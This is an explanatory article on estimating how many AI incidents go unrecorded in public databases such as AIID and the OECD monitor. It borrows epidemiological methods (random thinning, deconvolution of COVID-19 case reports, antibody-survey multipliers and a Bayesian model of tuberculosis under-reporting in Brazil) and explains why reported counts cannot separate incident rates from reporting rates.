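# Estimating unreported AI incidents with methods from disease surveillance

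## Why a count of reported incidents is not a count of incidents

In disease surveillance, public health agencies routinely track who has fallen ill, mostly through reports from doctors and laboratories. These reports always miss cases because some infected people never feel sick, many sick people don't seek care, and doctors sometimes forget to report a case they have diagnosed. Epidemiologists have spent decades developing ways to estimate the true number of cases from these incomplete records.

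An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays some part in harm or near harm, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist or a scammer cloning a daughter's voice. Public databases have recorded these events since about 2019. Their totals alone don't measure how dangerous AI is, though people often quote them as if they did. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating risk from the number of entries also requires knowing how widely people use the systems and how often an incident leads to a report. Health agencies face the same two gaps in their data and have ways of working around them, so some AI researchers have started borrowing their methods.

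### Three databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in 2020 and is run by a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a report, usually a news article. Human editors decide whether the event fits the database's definition of an incident, and they group articles about the same event into a single entry. In spring 2026, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions in the database (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). Just 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of those submissions, or 84 percent, and most of them pass on articles they happen to read. The contents of AIID therefore depend a good deal on what about 120 people read. By mid-November 2026 the newest entry was numbered 1828, though the numbering is only a rough guide to the count.

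The largest of the databases belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to choose its entries. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, where harm happened; hazards, where harm plausibly could have happened; and unrelated news. In spring AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, a total of 14,530 entries. On 5 December 2026 the combined total on OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* was about 19,660. Some of these entries have little substance. For example, one hazard from that day is a speech in which the head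 of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, warned about AI. The combined total is therefore a poor measure of harm, even without considering what is missing from it.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that Charlie Pownall started in 2019. It covers controversies over AI and automated systems as well as incidents, and like the other two, it draws largely on news reports.

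### A rising count

Other organizations republish AIID's yearly totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024 among the highlights of its chapter on responsible AI. That is a 55 percent rise, and the yearly total had stayed under 100 until 2022. Our World in Data plots the same series up to 2024 in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) and notes that the true number is probably higher.

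AIID recorded 55 percent more AI incidents in 2025 than in 2024, but the harm done by AI may not have risen by the same amount. Daniel Atherton, an editor at AIID, attributed part of the rise to closer media scrutiny of AI in an interview for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article (Booth, 2026). He also said that journalists cover only some incidents, and that only some of that coverage is submitted to the database.

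The count also depends on where editors choose to look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 entries that AIID added between May and July 2026. Reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo had led Atherton to search back through local news there and collect incidents that the foreign press had ignored. At least 15 of the entries concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. As Atherton warns, this doesn't mean that a tenth of the world's AI harm happened there. The same batch includes an earthquake-warning failure from February 2023, so an incident can also be added years after it happened.

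AIM's monthly count has also risen, to a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. The OECD notes on AIM's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while OECD staff described that share as stable in a conference talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026). Neither trend is much evidence about safety, because the share also depends on how much other AI news is published. If newspapers printed twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, the incident share would fall without anyone being safer.

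### How an event drops out of the record

AIID's Incident 1482 concerns a $13,000 extortion scam in March 2026, in which a purportedly AI-generated voice imitated the daughter of a Washington man. The scam entered the database only after several steps, and a similar event could have gone unrecorded if any one of them had failed.

Somebody had to notice the harm. A fake kidnapping call usually comes to light once the real daughter answers her phone, but a job applicant marked down by a screening program may never find out. Somebody then had to attribute the harm to AI. This step can be uncertain, as the word "purported" in the entry's title suggests, because a good mimic on a bad line might have sounded much the same. The victim also had to tell someone who could pass the story on, such as the police or a reporter, and people who have lost money to a scam are often too embarrassed to do so.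 A journalist had to think the story worth publishing, which is more likely for the first cloned-voice scam in a town than for the fiftieth. Finally, a contributor had to find the article and submit it, and an editor had to accept it.

Mengesha and colleagues describe this path as a funnel, which they divide into six filters rather than five steps, and they stress that the biases along it multiply. If 70 percent of events survive each of the five steps above, about 17 percent (0.7⁵) reach the database. If 80 percent survive each step, about 33 percent reach it, so the recorded count nearly doubles even though the number of events hasn't changed.

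Epidemiologists split the losses in two. Under-ascertainment covers the events that nobody detected, or that nobody brought to anyone who could report them: the infected person who never sees a doctor, or the scam victim who keeps quiet. Under-reporting covers the events that someone did detect but that never reached the record. The doctor who diagnoses a case and doesn't notify the health agency belongs here, and so does an AI company that finds a harmful conversation in its own logs and tells no one outside. (Writers also use "under-reporting" loosely for the whole shortfall.)

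The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A law that requires companies to report incidents can reduce under-reporting, since the companies already know about the events. It does not uncover harms that no company, doctor or police officer has noticed, so someone has to search for those.

### The model

Three quantities settle how many reports to expect. Exposure, written E, is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, such as miles driven or conversations held. The rate, λ, is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, which is roughly what people mean when they ask how dangerous a system is. The reporting probability, p, is the chance that an incident ends up in the record. Then:

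expected reports = E × λ × p

The product of the first two, E × λ, is the expected number of incidents that happen. The actual number in a given year, N, is called the latent count because nobody observes it directly. If incidents happen independently of one another, N follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of scattered events, with mean E × λ. Each of the N incidents is then recorded with probability p and otherwise missed, a process statisticians call random thinning.

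To find the distribution of the recorded count, Y, one takes each possible N, multiplies its probability by the chance that exactly y of the N incidents survive, and adds up the results over all n from y upwards:

Suppose AI incidents follow a Poisson distribution with mean Eλ, where E is the amount of exposure and λ is the incident rate per unit of exposure, and each incident is reported independently with probability p. If n is the number of incidents and Y is the number reported, then P(Y = y) = Σ [e^(−Eλ) (Eλ)^n / n!] × [n! / (y! (n − y)!)] p^y (1 − p)^(n − y) = e^(−Eλp) (Eλp)^y / y!, where the sum is over all n ≥ y. The reported count therefore also follows a Poisson distribution, but with mean Eλp. Because λ and p appear only as a product, reported counts alone can't distinguish a change in the incident rate from a change in the probability of reporting, even when E is known.

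The terms in (1 − p) sum to e^(Eλ(1 − p)), which cancels part of the first factor and leaves another Poisson distribution, with mean Eλp.

Even when exposure is known, the distribution of Y depends on λ and p only through their product, so an analyst can't estimate either one from the count alone. A count of 100 reports could come from 200 incidents of which half were reported, or from 10,000 incidents of which 1% were reported. The correction factor, the number by which to multiply the reported count to estimate the true count, is 1/p, which is 2 in the first case and 100 in the second.

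Fifty years of counts under the same conditions would give a very precise estimate of λp, the product of the incident rate and the probability that an incident is reported. They still wouldn't separate the two, because a higher λ with a proportionally lower p would fit the counts equally well. In statistical terms, the rate is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data could determine it without outside assumptions.

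If the number of incidents per year follows a Poisson distribution, the year-to-year variation in reported counts doesn't show what share of incidents is reported. An average of 200 incidents a year, each with an even chance of entering the record, gives a yearly count with a standard deviation of 10. So does an average of 10,000 incidents, each with a chance of one in a hundred. The standard deviations would be about 7 and 10 if exactly 200 or 10,000 incidents happened every year, but incidents don't arrive in fixed yearly numbers. The model also simplifies by assuming that reports are independent and that every entry is a real, separate incident. In practice, one news story prompts others, and a database may split one event into two.

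The same ambiguity affects trends. In the made-up figures below, the baseline year yields 100 expected reports, and each other row yields 200.

| | Uses of the system | Incidents per 10,000 uses | Incidents | Chance of a report | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Twice the use | 20 million | 2 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Twice the danger | 10 million | 4 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
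| Twice the reporting | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Four times the use, half the danger | 40 million | 1 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |

In the last row, the system has become twice as safe per use, but the count has still doubled. A newspaper reader who sees only the right-hand column can't tell that the system has become safer.

A pattern like the one in that last row may have occurred with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues studied how many conversations with American users involved a chatbot encouraging suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failing to discourage them. They found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Using OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT and data on web traffic, they also estimated that conversations in which people sought support over suicide or self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while the number that chatbots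 mishandled rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share mishandled fell from 60 percent to about a third.

With those estimates in the model, exposure contributes a factor of 3 to the sixfold rise and the rate a factor of about 0.56, so reporting has to contribute the remaining 3.6. The implied reporting probability rises from a little under one entry per million mishandled conversations to three per million, which would mean a correction factor of more than 300,000 in 2025.

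These numbers are uncertain. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe individual people; the rest are safety tests and general stories about many users. Counting only those six lowers the reporting factor from 3.6 to 1.8. The estimate of 4 million applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, and the failure rates come from conversations that OpenAI had selected as challenging, so the true total is probably lower. The units also don't match well, since newspapers will report a suicide but hardly ever a single bad reply. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation with rough error margins, and it gave a weight of only 59 percent to the interpretation that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Still, the sixfold rise in entries is a poor guide to the change in harm per conversation, which quite possibly fell.

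### Why entries go missing

In real records, some incidents are more likely to be reported than others, although the discussion so far has assumed that all are equally likely. How well an analyst can correct for the missing data depends on why they are missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a case is missing is unrelated to anything about the case. This happens, for example, when a laboratory technician drops a rack of blood samples that were in no particular order, or when an AI company's reviewers read a randomly chosen one in every thousand chatbot conversations. The remaining data are representative of the whole, but estimating the total still requires knowing the sampling fraction. The company can multiply the number of incidents its reviewers find by 1,000 because it chose the fraction, while an outsider who saw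 only the reviewed conversations wouldn't know what number to multiply by.

Data are missing at random, as opposed to missing completely at random, when the chance that a value is missing depends only on things the analyst can see. Suppose a hospital tests older patients for influenza more often than younger ones, knows everyone's age, and chooses whom to test within each age group without regard to who is infected. The analyst can then estimate the infected share of each group and weight it by the number of patients in that group. The AI company could do the same if its reviewers read more conversations from teenagers' accounts than from adults', provided it knew every account holder's age.

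Missing data are hardest to handle when they are missing not at random, meaning that the chance a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, people with mild infections tend not to get tested, so the untested differ from the tested in severity, which is what the agency wants to measure. Similarly, a death after long conversations with a chatbot makes the news, while a conversation that left someone slightly worse off does not, and there are no severity scores for the conversations that went unreported.

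News-based databases miss some kinds of incidents more than others. Stanford HAI observes that the AI Incident Database (AIID) leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. The language bias could be corrected if anyone knew how many incidents happen in each language area, but nobody does. The visibility bias is harder to correct, because more visible incidents tend to be more severe and to have victims with more money and public voice. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Multiplying the number of recorded incidents by a constant won't account for such cases, because the recorded incidents are of a different kind.

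Nor can an analyst check from the record alone whether its gaps depend on unseen values. The check would need the missing values.

Health agencies address this problem by using information that the case count doesn't contain. They may test a random sample of people, whether or not those people feel ill, or compare two institutions' lists of cases of the same disease. Sometimes they can use an earlier study that measured how often doctors report cases. Such information helps them estimate the reporting probability, or the latent count itself, without relying on the reports alone. No one can assume that such information exists for AI incidents, and it may well exist for some kinds of harm but not others.

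## COVID-19 infections reconstructed from dated case reports

The model in the last section used totals without dates, but records also arrive late. AIID's entry on the earthquake-warning failure was more than three years late. During the COVID-19 pandemic, reports to American health agencies were delayed by days. Each day the agencies published the number of newly reported cases, but most of those people had caught the virus at least a week earlier.

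Statisticians can use a method called deconvolution to estimate when infections occurred from the dates they were reported. The method requires daily report counts and a good estimate of the delay between infection and report. It doesn't account for infections that were never reported, which have to be estimated from a different kind of evidence.

### Reports as a blend of earlier infections

According to *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026), symptoms usually appear about five days after exposure, and the case is usually reported about five days after that. Some reports take much longer. A delay distribution gives the probability of each possible delay between infection and report, among infections that are eventually reported.

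The reports that come in on a given day are therefore a blend: a few of yesterday's infections, more of last week's, a few stragglers from last month. As a formula:

expected reports on day t = p × [π(0) x(t) + π(1) x(t − 1) + π(2) x(t − 2) + …]

Here x(t) is the number of people who catch the virus on day t, and π(k) is the chance that a report takes k days. The reporting probability, p, is the same as in the last section, and epidemiologists usually call it the ascertainment rate. The sum in brackets is a convolution.

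In a hypothetical epidemic, 100 people are infected on day 1, 200 on day 2 and 100 on day 3. Only 10 percent of infections are ever reported, and those reports arrive zero, one or two days after infection, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports of day 1's infections | 2 | 5 | 3 | | |
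| Reports of day 2's infections | | 4 | 10 | 6 | |
| Reports of day 3's infections | | | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Expected reports | 2 | 9 | 15 | 11 | 3 |

Infections peak on day 2 and reports on day 3. The infections occur over three days but the reports are spread over five, so shifting the report curve back by a day wouldn't recover the shape of the infection curve.

### Working backwards

An analyst who sees only the bottom row and knows the delay probabilities can work out the reportable infections one day at a time. The 2 reports on day 1 are a fifth of that day's reportable infections, so there were 2 / 0.2 = 10 of them. Five of those 10 are reported on day 2. The other 4 of day 2's 9 reports come from that day's own infections, so day 2 had 4 / 0.2 = 20 reportable infections. The same calculation gives 10 for day 3.

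The reconstructed daily infections are 10, 20 and 10. The peak is correctly back on day 2, but each count is a tenth of the true number. Dividing by p = 0.1 would correct the counts, but the value of p has to come from other data, because dated reports are no better than totals for estimating it.

Real counts vary around their expected values. Suppose day 1 has 3 reports instead of 2 and everything else stays the same. The same arithmetic then gives 15 infections on day 1, 7.5 on day 2, 33.75 on day 3 and about −41 on day 4, which is impossible. The calculation divides by 0.2, so an error of one report becomes an error of five infections. It then subtracts too much from day 2's reports and divides by 0.2 again, which makes the day 2 estimate too low and, in turn, the day 3 estimate too high. The errors alternate in sign and keep growing.

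Later reports can partly correct this. If there had been 33.75 infections on day 3, about 19 reports should have come in on day 4, but only 11 did. A least-squares fit to all five daily counts gives roughly 11.2, 18.8 and 10.6 infections for the three days. These are fairly good estimates, but they assume that nobody was infected after day 3. In a real epidemic, each new day of reports adds a new day of infections to estimate, so there are about as many unknowns as data points, and a curve that swings sharply from day to day can fit the noise perfectly.

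Analysts usually address this with regularisation, which penalises rough curves and accepts a slightly worse match to the reports in exchange for a smoother estimate. This is an outside assumption too, though a mild one, since infections rarely jump from 8 to 34 overnight. However, it also blunts real sudden changes, such as those on the day a lockdown starts.

Starting in the 1980s, epidemiologists applied the same idea, called back-calculation, to HIV. They worked back from the dates of AIDS diagnoses to the dates of infection, around ten years earlier.

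### American states and counties, day by day

In *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021) applied deconvolution to the 50 states and the 200 most populous counties. They worked back to the day symptoms began, not the day of infection.

For the delays, Jahja and colleagues used a line list, a table with one row per patient, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In September 2021 it held about 30 million rows, against 39 million cases in the public counts. More than half the rows had no date for the start of symptoms, and Texas was almost absent. Where a report date was missing, some states had apparently copied in the symptom date. A delay of zero could therefore mean that the case was reported the same day or that the report date was unknown, so they discarded all the zeros.

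For each date, they took the patients whose symptoms had begun in the previous 90 days and counted how many were reported after one day, two days, and so on up to 45. They then smoothed these counts with a gamma distribution that had the same mean and variance as the delays. Because the 90-day window moves with the date, the estimated delays can change over time. Reporting became much faster between mid-2020 and mid-2021. The median delay was 8 days in mid-November 2020.

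Because of gaps in the data, they couldn't estimate a separate delay distribution for each place, so they used one for the whole country. However, they state that they don't believe delays are the same everywhere. If reports in one state took three days longer than the national distribution implies, that state's estimated infections would be dated about three days too late.

With the delays in hand, they looked for the infection curve x that makes the following as small as possible, where y(t) is the number of reports on day t:

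Σ [y(t) − Σ π(k) x(t − k)]² + w × Σ |x(t) − 4x(t − 1) + 6x(t − 2) − 4x(t − 3) + x(t − 4)|

The squared term measures how far the actual reports are from those the curve implies. The term between the bars measures roughness. It is zero whenever the values for five consecutive days lie on a cubic curve, so the penalty favours curves made of a few smooth cubic pieces. In the small example above, the correct curve (10, 20, 10, 0, 0) has a roughness of 10. The zigzag caused by one extra report has a roughness of about 416 when extended to day 5, so even a modest penalty rules it out.

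The weight w sets how much smoothness counts. To choose it, the researchers hid every third day of the curve, filled each gap with the average of its neighbours, and kept the weight whose implied reports came closest to the real ones.

### The last few days

Health officials mostly want to know about this week's infections, few of which have been reported yet. In the example, only a fifth of the reports of day 3's infections have arrived by the end of that day. Estimating the present from reports that are still coming in is called nowcasting. Ordinary deconvolution does this poorly because the most recent part of its curve fluctuates widely with each new report.

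Jahja and colleagues steadied the end of the curve by forcing it to finish in a straight line and by adding a second penalty on day-to-day changes. The penalty gets heavier towards the present, in inverse proportion to the share of each day's reports that should have arrived so far.

The line list has the same gap for recent dates. A patient whose symptoms began four days ago is on the list only if the report took less than four days, so recent patients make the delays look shorter than they are. The reconstruction therefore estimated the share of long delays from older patients, whose reports have had time to arrive, and used recent patients only to divide the remaining share among the short delays.

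The researchers also used five signals that change sooner than case reports. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from a survey asking Facebook users about illness around them, and one from Google searches about losing smell or taste. They fitted a simple formula to convert each signal into an estimate of infections. They added a sixth prediction based on recent infection estimates, then averaged whichever predictions were available.

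The tests covered days from October 2020 to June 2021 and used only the case counts available on each date. For infections up to six days back, the plain average did better than deconvolution alone. At seven days the two were about equal, and further back deconvolution did better. The average was rarely the best method on any given day, but it was never the worst. The two techniques for steadying the end of the curve helped even more than the extra signals did.

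This test compared estimates with the curve that the same kind of deconvolution produced months later, once all the reports were in. It therefore measures how quickly the estimates stabilize, but not whether they are accurate, because the later curve relies on the same national delays and the same incomplete reports. Jahja and colleagues say explicitly that they are estimating the infections that eventually appear in case reports. Anyone who learns from another source that a share a of infections goes untested can multiply the curve by 1/(1 − a) to include them.

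### When the reporting probability moves

For some purposes the level doesn't matter. Epidemiologists often want the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. R links today's infections to earlier ones:

x(t) = R(t) × [g(1) x(t − 1) + g(2) x(t − 2) + …]

where g(k) is the share of transmissions that happen k days after the infecting person caught the virus. If every x is a tenth of its true value, both sides shrink by the same factor and R stays as it was.

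ConvRt, the method of Goldwasser and colleagues, estimates R in two stages. The first is a deconvolution much like the one above, but it represents infections with a spline, a chain of cubic pieces that join at fixed points (every five days in their tests), and models the counts as Poisson instead of minimising squared gaps. The second stage holds those infections fixed and finds the smooth R curve that best reproduces the reports. Estimating both at once is much harder because the model multiplies the two unknowns together.

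ConvRt's average error ranged from 0.006 to 0.038 on six simulated epidemics in which the true R was known. EpiEstim, a popular program that treats each report as if it were an infection on that day, had errors from 0.03 to 0.30. EpiNow2, which models the delay between infection and report, came close to ConvRt, so most of the improvement over EpiEstim seems to come from handling delays at all. EpiNow2 took between 36 minutes and more than two hours for each fit, while ConvRt took one to three seconds.

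Estimates of R for the last few days are still unreliable. A fit made after the season put R for flu in the United States at about 0.9 on 31 December 2023, meaning that infections were declining. The estimates made on the day were 1.0 from ConvRt and 1.1 from EpiNow2. ConvRt missed the decline almost completely with heavy smoothing at the end of the curve, and overshot with very light smoothing and a flexible curve. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that the data can't fully determine how much smoothing to use there, and suggest trying a range.

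All of this assumes that p is constant. ConvRt can handle a p that changes over time, but the user has to supply its values from another source. Estimating them along with everything else is, in the paper's word, "underspecified". This is the same problem as in the last section, except that p now varies over time.

Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus every day. On 1 March a test site opens, and the reporting probability rises from 10 to 20 percent for everyone infected from then on. Over the next couple of weeks, daily reports climb from 100 to 200. Deconvolution traces the climb back to 1 March and gives a curve on which infections double that day. The curve fits the reports perfectly, as it would if infections had really doubled. The estimated R rises sharply, then falls back to 1 once the earlier infections in the formula also have the higher reporting probability.

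In *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19*, Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020) simulated epidemics in a population of one million to measure how changes in testing and reporting affect estimates of R. A sudden change in who could get a test temporarily biased the estimates by as much as a factor of two. A gradual rise in the share of cases detected made the epidemic appear to grow faster than it did. Changes in the reporting delay also distorted the estimates and were the hardest to detect.

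The share of tests that come back positive often shifts when testing rules change, so it gives some warning of such changes, but it can be ambiguous. In the United States, that share rose from the middle of March 2020, and Pitzer and colleagues saw two possible reasons. Testing may have been reaching a larger fraction of infected people, in which case the estimates of R at the time were too high. Or laboratories may have been running out of capacity and saving tests for the people most likely to be infected, in which case the estimates may have been fine.

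### Where the level comes from

Early in the pandemic, CDC staff estimated p with multipliers. *Estimated incidence of COVID-19 illness and hospitalization* (Reese, Iuliano and colleagues, 2020) started from the 6.9 million confirmed cases with symptoms that the national system recorded between 27 February and 30 September 2020. A sick person became one of those cases only if they sought care or a test, were tested, and tested positive. These are the steps of the funnel from the last section, with a measured percentage for each, and multiplying the percentages gives p.

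Reese and colleagues took the share of sick people who seek care from volunteers who log their symptoms on two websites, COVID Near You and Flu Near You. They took the share who get a test from the same volunteers and from electronic health records. A review of earlier studies suggested that a test misses between 2 and 21 percent of infected patients. The researchers calculated separate factors by age, period and whether the patient was in hospital, and drew 10,000 random combinations of plausible values to get a margin of error.

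There were an estimated 2.5 hospital patients for every one recorded and 7.1 people ill at home for every one recorded, for a total of 44.8 million illnesses. Adding people who never felt sick brought the estimate to 52.9 million infections, with a 95 percent range of 42.5 to 66.8 million. About 1 in 7.7 infections was recorded.

The multiplier is only as reliable as the least certain percentage used to calculate it. A factor of 7.1 could arise if 40 percent of sick people sought care, clinics tested 40 percent of those, and 88 percent of the tests detected the infection. If 60 percent had sought care, the factor would drop to 4.7. The volunteers were people with coughs and fevers, many of whom presumably had something other than COVID-19. If people with COVID-19 were more likely to see a doctor than the other volunteers, the multiplier is too large. *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic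 (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, which used a version of the model for the 2009 flu pandemic, included a step for confirmed cases that never get passed on to the national count. The COVID-19 version leaves out this step, which makes the multiplier smaller.

Antibody surveys can detect infections that nobody reported, because an infection usually leaves antibodies in the blood whether or not the person felt ill or saw a doctor. An applicant whom a hiring program wrongly marked down has no comparable marker. *Undiagnosed SARS-CoV-2 seropositivity during the first 6 months of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of about 8,000 American adults without a COVID-19 diagnosis, conducted between May and July 2020. After weighting, 4.6 percent of them had antibodies, which implies 4.8 undiagnosed infections for each diagnosed one, with a range from 2.8 to 6.8. Doctors had therefore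 diagnosed roughly 1 infection in 6.

Other evidence suggests that the total from multipliers was too high. Bajema, Wiegand and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in the US as of September 2020*, tested 177,919 blood samples left over from routine medical care. From July to September, the estimated share of people with antibodies stayed below 10 percent in 42 of the 49 states and other jurisdictions with estimates. The 52.9 million infections estimated by Reese and colleagues would be 16 percent of the country. The gap is wide, even allowing for the fact that their count runs to the end of September and that people who have blood drawn for routine care aren't a random sample.

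A later estimate is even harder to reconcile with that of Reese and colleagues. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Infections from Deaths, Confirmed Cases, Tests, and Random Surveys* (2021) puts the American total at about 54 million on 6 January 2021, with 1 infection in 2.6 confirmed. That is barely more than Reese and colleagues had estimated for fourteen weeks earlier, although confirmed cases had roughly tripled in between. CDC's *Estimated Disease Burden of COVID-19* (2020), updated that December, raised the agency's own figure to 91 million infections for a period that ended no later than November. The two totals can't both be right, and the antibody surveys are closer to the lower one. The 13 percent is probably a low estimate of the share of infections recorded by September 2020.

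The share of infections that were reported varied too much by time and place for a single percentage to fit the whole pandemic. *Global SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence from January 2020 to April 2022*, which pools national antibody surveys, gives a worldwide median of 51 infections per reported case in the third quarter of 2020 and 10.5 in the third quarter of 2021. In the third quarter of 2021, the ratio was 1.8 in the rich countries of the Americas and 177 in Africa.

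Lobay, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Incident COVID-19 infections before Omicron in the U.S*, combined the two methods. They used deconvolution to date the infections and antibody surveys to estimate the number of infections per reported case, which varies by state and week. They also replaced the single national delay with delays for each state and date, and allowed for variants that make people ill sooner. To estimate infections per reported case, they compared the weekly rise in antibodies with that week's deconvolved cases. Suppose 10 percent of a state's people have antibodies one week and 10.5 percent the next. Some people lose their antibodies each week, about 0.8 percent of carriers in an early version of the work that Tibshirani, McDonald and Lobay (2023) presented to CDC, *Estimating latent infections*. At that rate, the 10 percent would have fallen to 9.92 percent without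 new infections, so new infections account for the other 0.58 points. If that week's deconvolved cases come to 0.1 percent of the population, there were 5.8 infections for each reported one (ignoring people who caught the virus twice).

An error of 0.2 points in either survey would move that answer to anywhere between 3.8 and 7.8, so Lobay and colleagues had to smooth the reporting ratio over time as well. This smoothing would make a sudden change in testing look gradual.

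The results suggest that a constant correction factor would not work. Maryland reported about 22 percent of infections in the first large wave studied and 7 percent during the Delta wave in 2021. With a drop that large, infections could have tripled without changing the case count. In North and South Dakota, the reconstruction shows a wave in the spring of 2021 that is barely visible in the reported cases. In Montana, infections during Delta peaked 41 days before cases did. This gap is far longer than an ordinary reporting delay, which suggests that the reporting probability was changing during the wave.

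In one of the paper's own checks, the reconstructed infections correlated less strongly with hospital admissions than raw case counts did. Admissions followed infections, as expected, with a lag of about 13 days, but the average correlation was only 0.48. For case counts it was 0.69, with a lag of one day. This may be because cases and admissions both depend on sick people getting tested. Even so, the check provides no independent evidence that the reconstructed curves are closer to the truth than the case counts.

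Lobay and colleagues ended their reconstruction at the end of November 2021 because antibody surveys would soon be unable to track new infections. The Omicron variant infected so many people that nearly everyone soon had antibodies, and a share already close to 100 percent can't rise much when more people fall ill. Random swab surveys don't have this limit because they detect current infections. The follow-up study *From wastewater to infection estimates* adds measurements of the virus in sewage for the Omicron period. Doctors and laboratories have since stopped reporting COVID-19 cases to CDC, and CDC's *Preliminary Estimates of COVID-19 Burden* start from hospital admissions instead.

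## Tuberculosis in Brazil: a model that needs outside knowledge of the reporting rate

For COVID-19, antibody surveys let American researchers estimate a separate reporting probability for each state and week. Researchers studying tuberculosis (TB) in Brazil wanted to know how many cases each district misses, but they had only a rough estimate of the share of cases detected nationwide.

TB is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs, and it killed an estimated 7,300 people in Brazil in 2016. Doctors must report every case to a national register, but some patients never get a diagnosis. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) analyses the register's yearly counts for 2012 to 2014 in 557 microregions, which are groups of neighbouring municipalities, and treats every count as possibly incomplete.

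### One layer for the disease, one for the reporting

In the notation of the first section, with E for the population of a microregion, the model is:

true cases ~ Poisson(E × λ)

recorded cases ~ Binomial(true cases, p)

The second line is the random thinning of the first section. Both λ and p vary between microregions, and each has its own formula:

log λ = a + unemployment + urbanisation + crowding + indigenous share + local effects

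log[p / (1 − p)] = b + treatment timeliness + local effect

Each named term stands for a line or curve that the model fits to that variable, called a covariate. The first four covariates describe social conditions that may affect how much TB there is. Treatment timeliness, the share of TB patients who start treatment within a day, is a rough measure of how well resourced the local TB programme is. The local effects account for variation that the covariates don't explain. In the disease part of the model, these effects are mostly similar between neighbouring microregions.

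The left side of the last formula is the log-odds of reporting, which is 0 when p is 50 percent and 2 when p is 88 percent. Using log-odds keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the covariates are. The constants a and b set the overall levels, so b is the log-odds of reporting in a microregion with average timeliness.

Stoner and colleagues fitted the model by Bayesian methods. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of an unknown is before we see the data. It combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. Most of the priors were vague, but the one for b was informative. The World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated that Brazil detected 91 percent of its TB cases in 2012, 84 percent in 2013 and 87 percent in 2014, with wide 95 percent intervals of 78 to 100, 73 to 99 and 75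 to 100. Stoner and colleagues converted these figures into a normal prior for b with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, then raised the standard deviation to 0.6 to be safe. In percentages, the final prior is centred on 88, with a 95 percent range of about 70 to 96.

The results for TB rates are plausible. Microregions with unemployment above 15 percent had over twice the TB rate of those below 5 percent, probably because homelessness and imprisonment, two major risk factors, are more common where jobs are scarce. Highly urban microregions also had over twice the rate of the least urban ones. The reporting probability, p, rose steadily with timeliness, the share of patients who started treatment within a day. It was about two-thirds as high where that share was below a tenth as where it was above nine-tenths.

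Stoner and colleagues conclude that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year. The prior alone allows for about that many. In a year with 75,000 recorded cases, roughly Brazil's level, about 3,000 cases would be missing if the reporting probability were 96 percent, about 10,000 if it were 88 percent, and about 32,000 if it were 70 percent.

### Why the reports can't choose between rate and reporting

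As in the first section, recorded counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean Eλp, which contains λ and p only as a product. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed count y as a function of λ and p, is therefore the same for all pairs of values with the same product. A Bayesian analysis still gives a definite answer, but among pairs with the same product, the posterior is proportional to the prior.

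When Stoner and colleagues checked the model against the recorded counts, its 95 percent intervals contained about 99.6 percent of them. But a model with twice as much TB and half the reporting rate would predict the same recorded counts, so the good fit doesn't show that the estimates of total TB and the reporting rate are right.

Either the informative prior or validation data, meaning some counts known to be complete, can separate λ from p. If a team went door to door in ten microregions and found every case, p would be 1 there and the counts would give λ directly. The formula for λ could then predict the true cases elsewhere, as long as unemployment and the other covariates affect TB the same way everywhere. In simulations by Stoner and colleagues, adding some complete counts reduced the error more than a tighter prior did. They used a prior for the Brazilian data because no complete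 counts existed for microregions.

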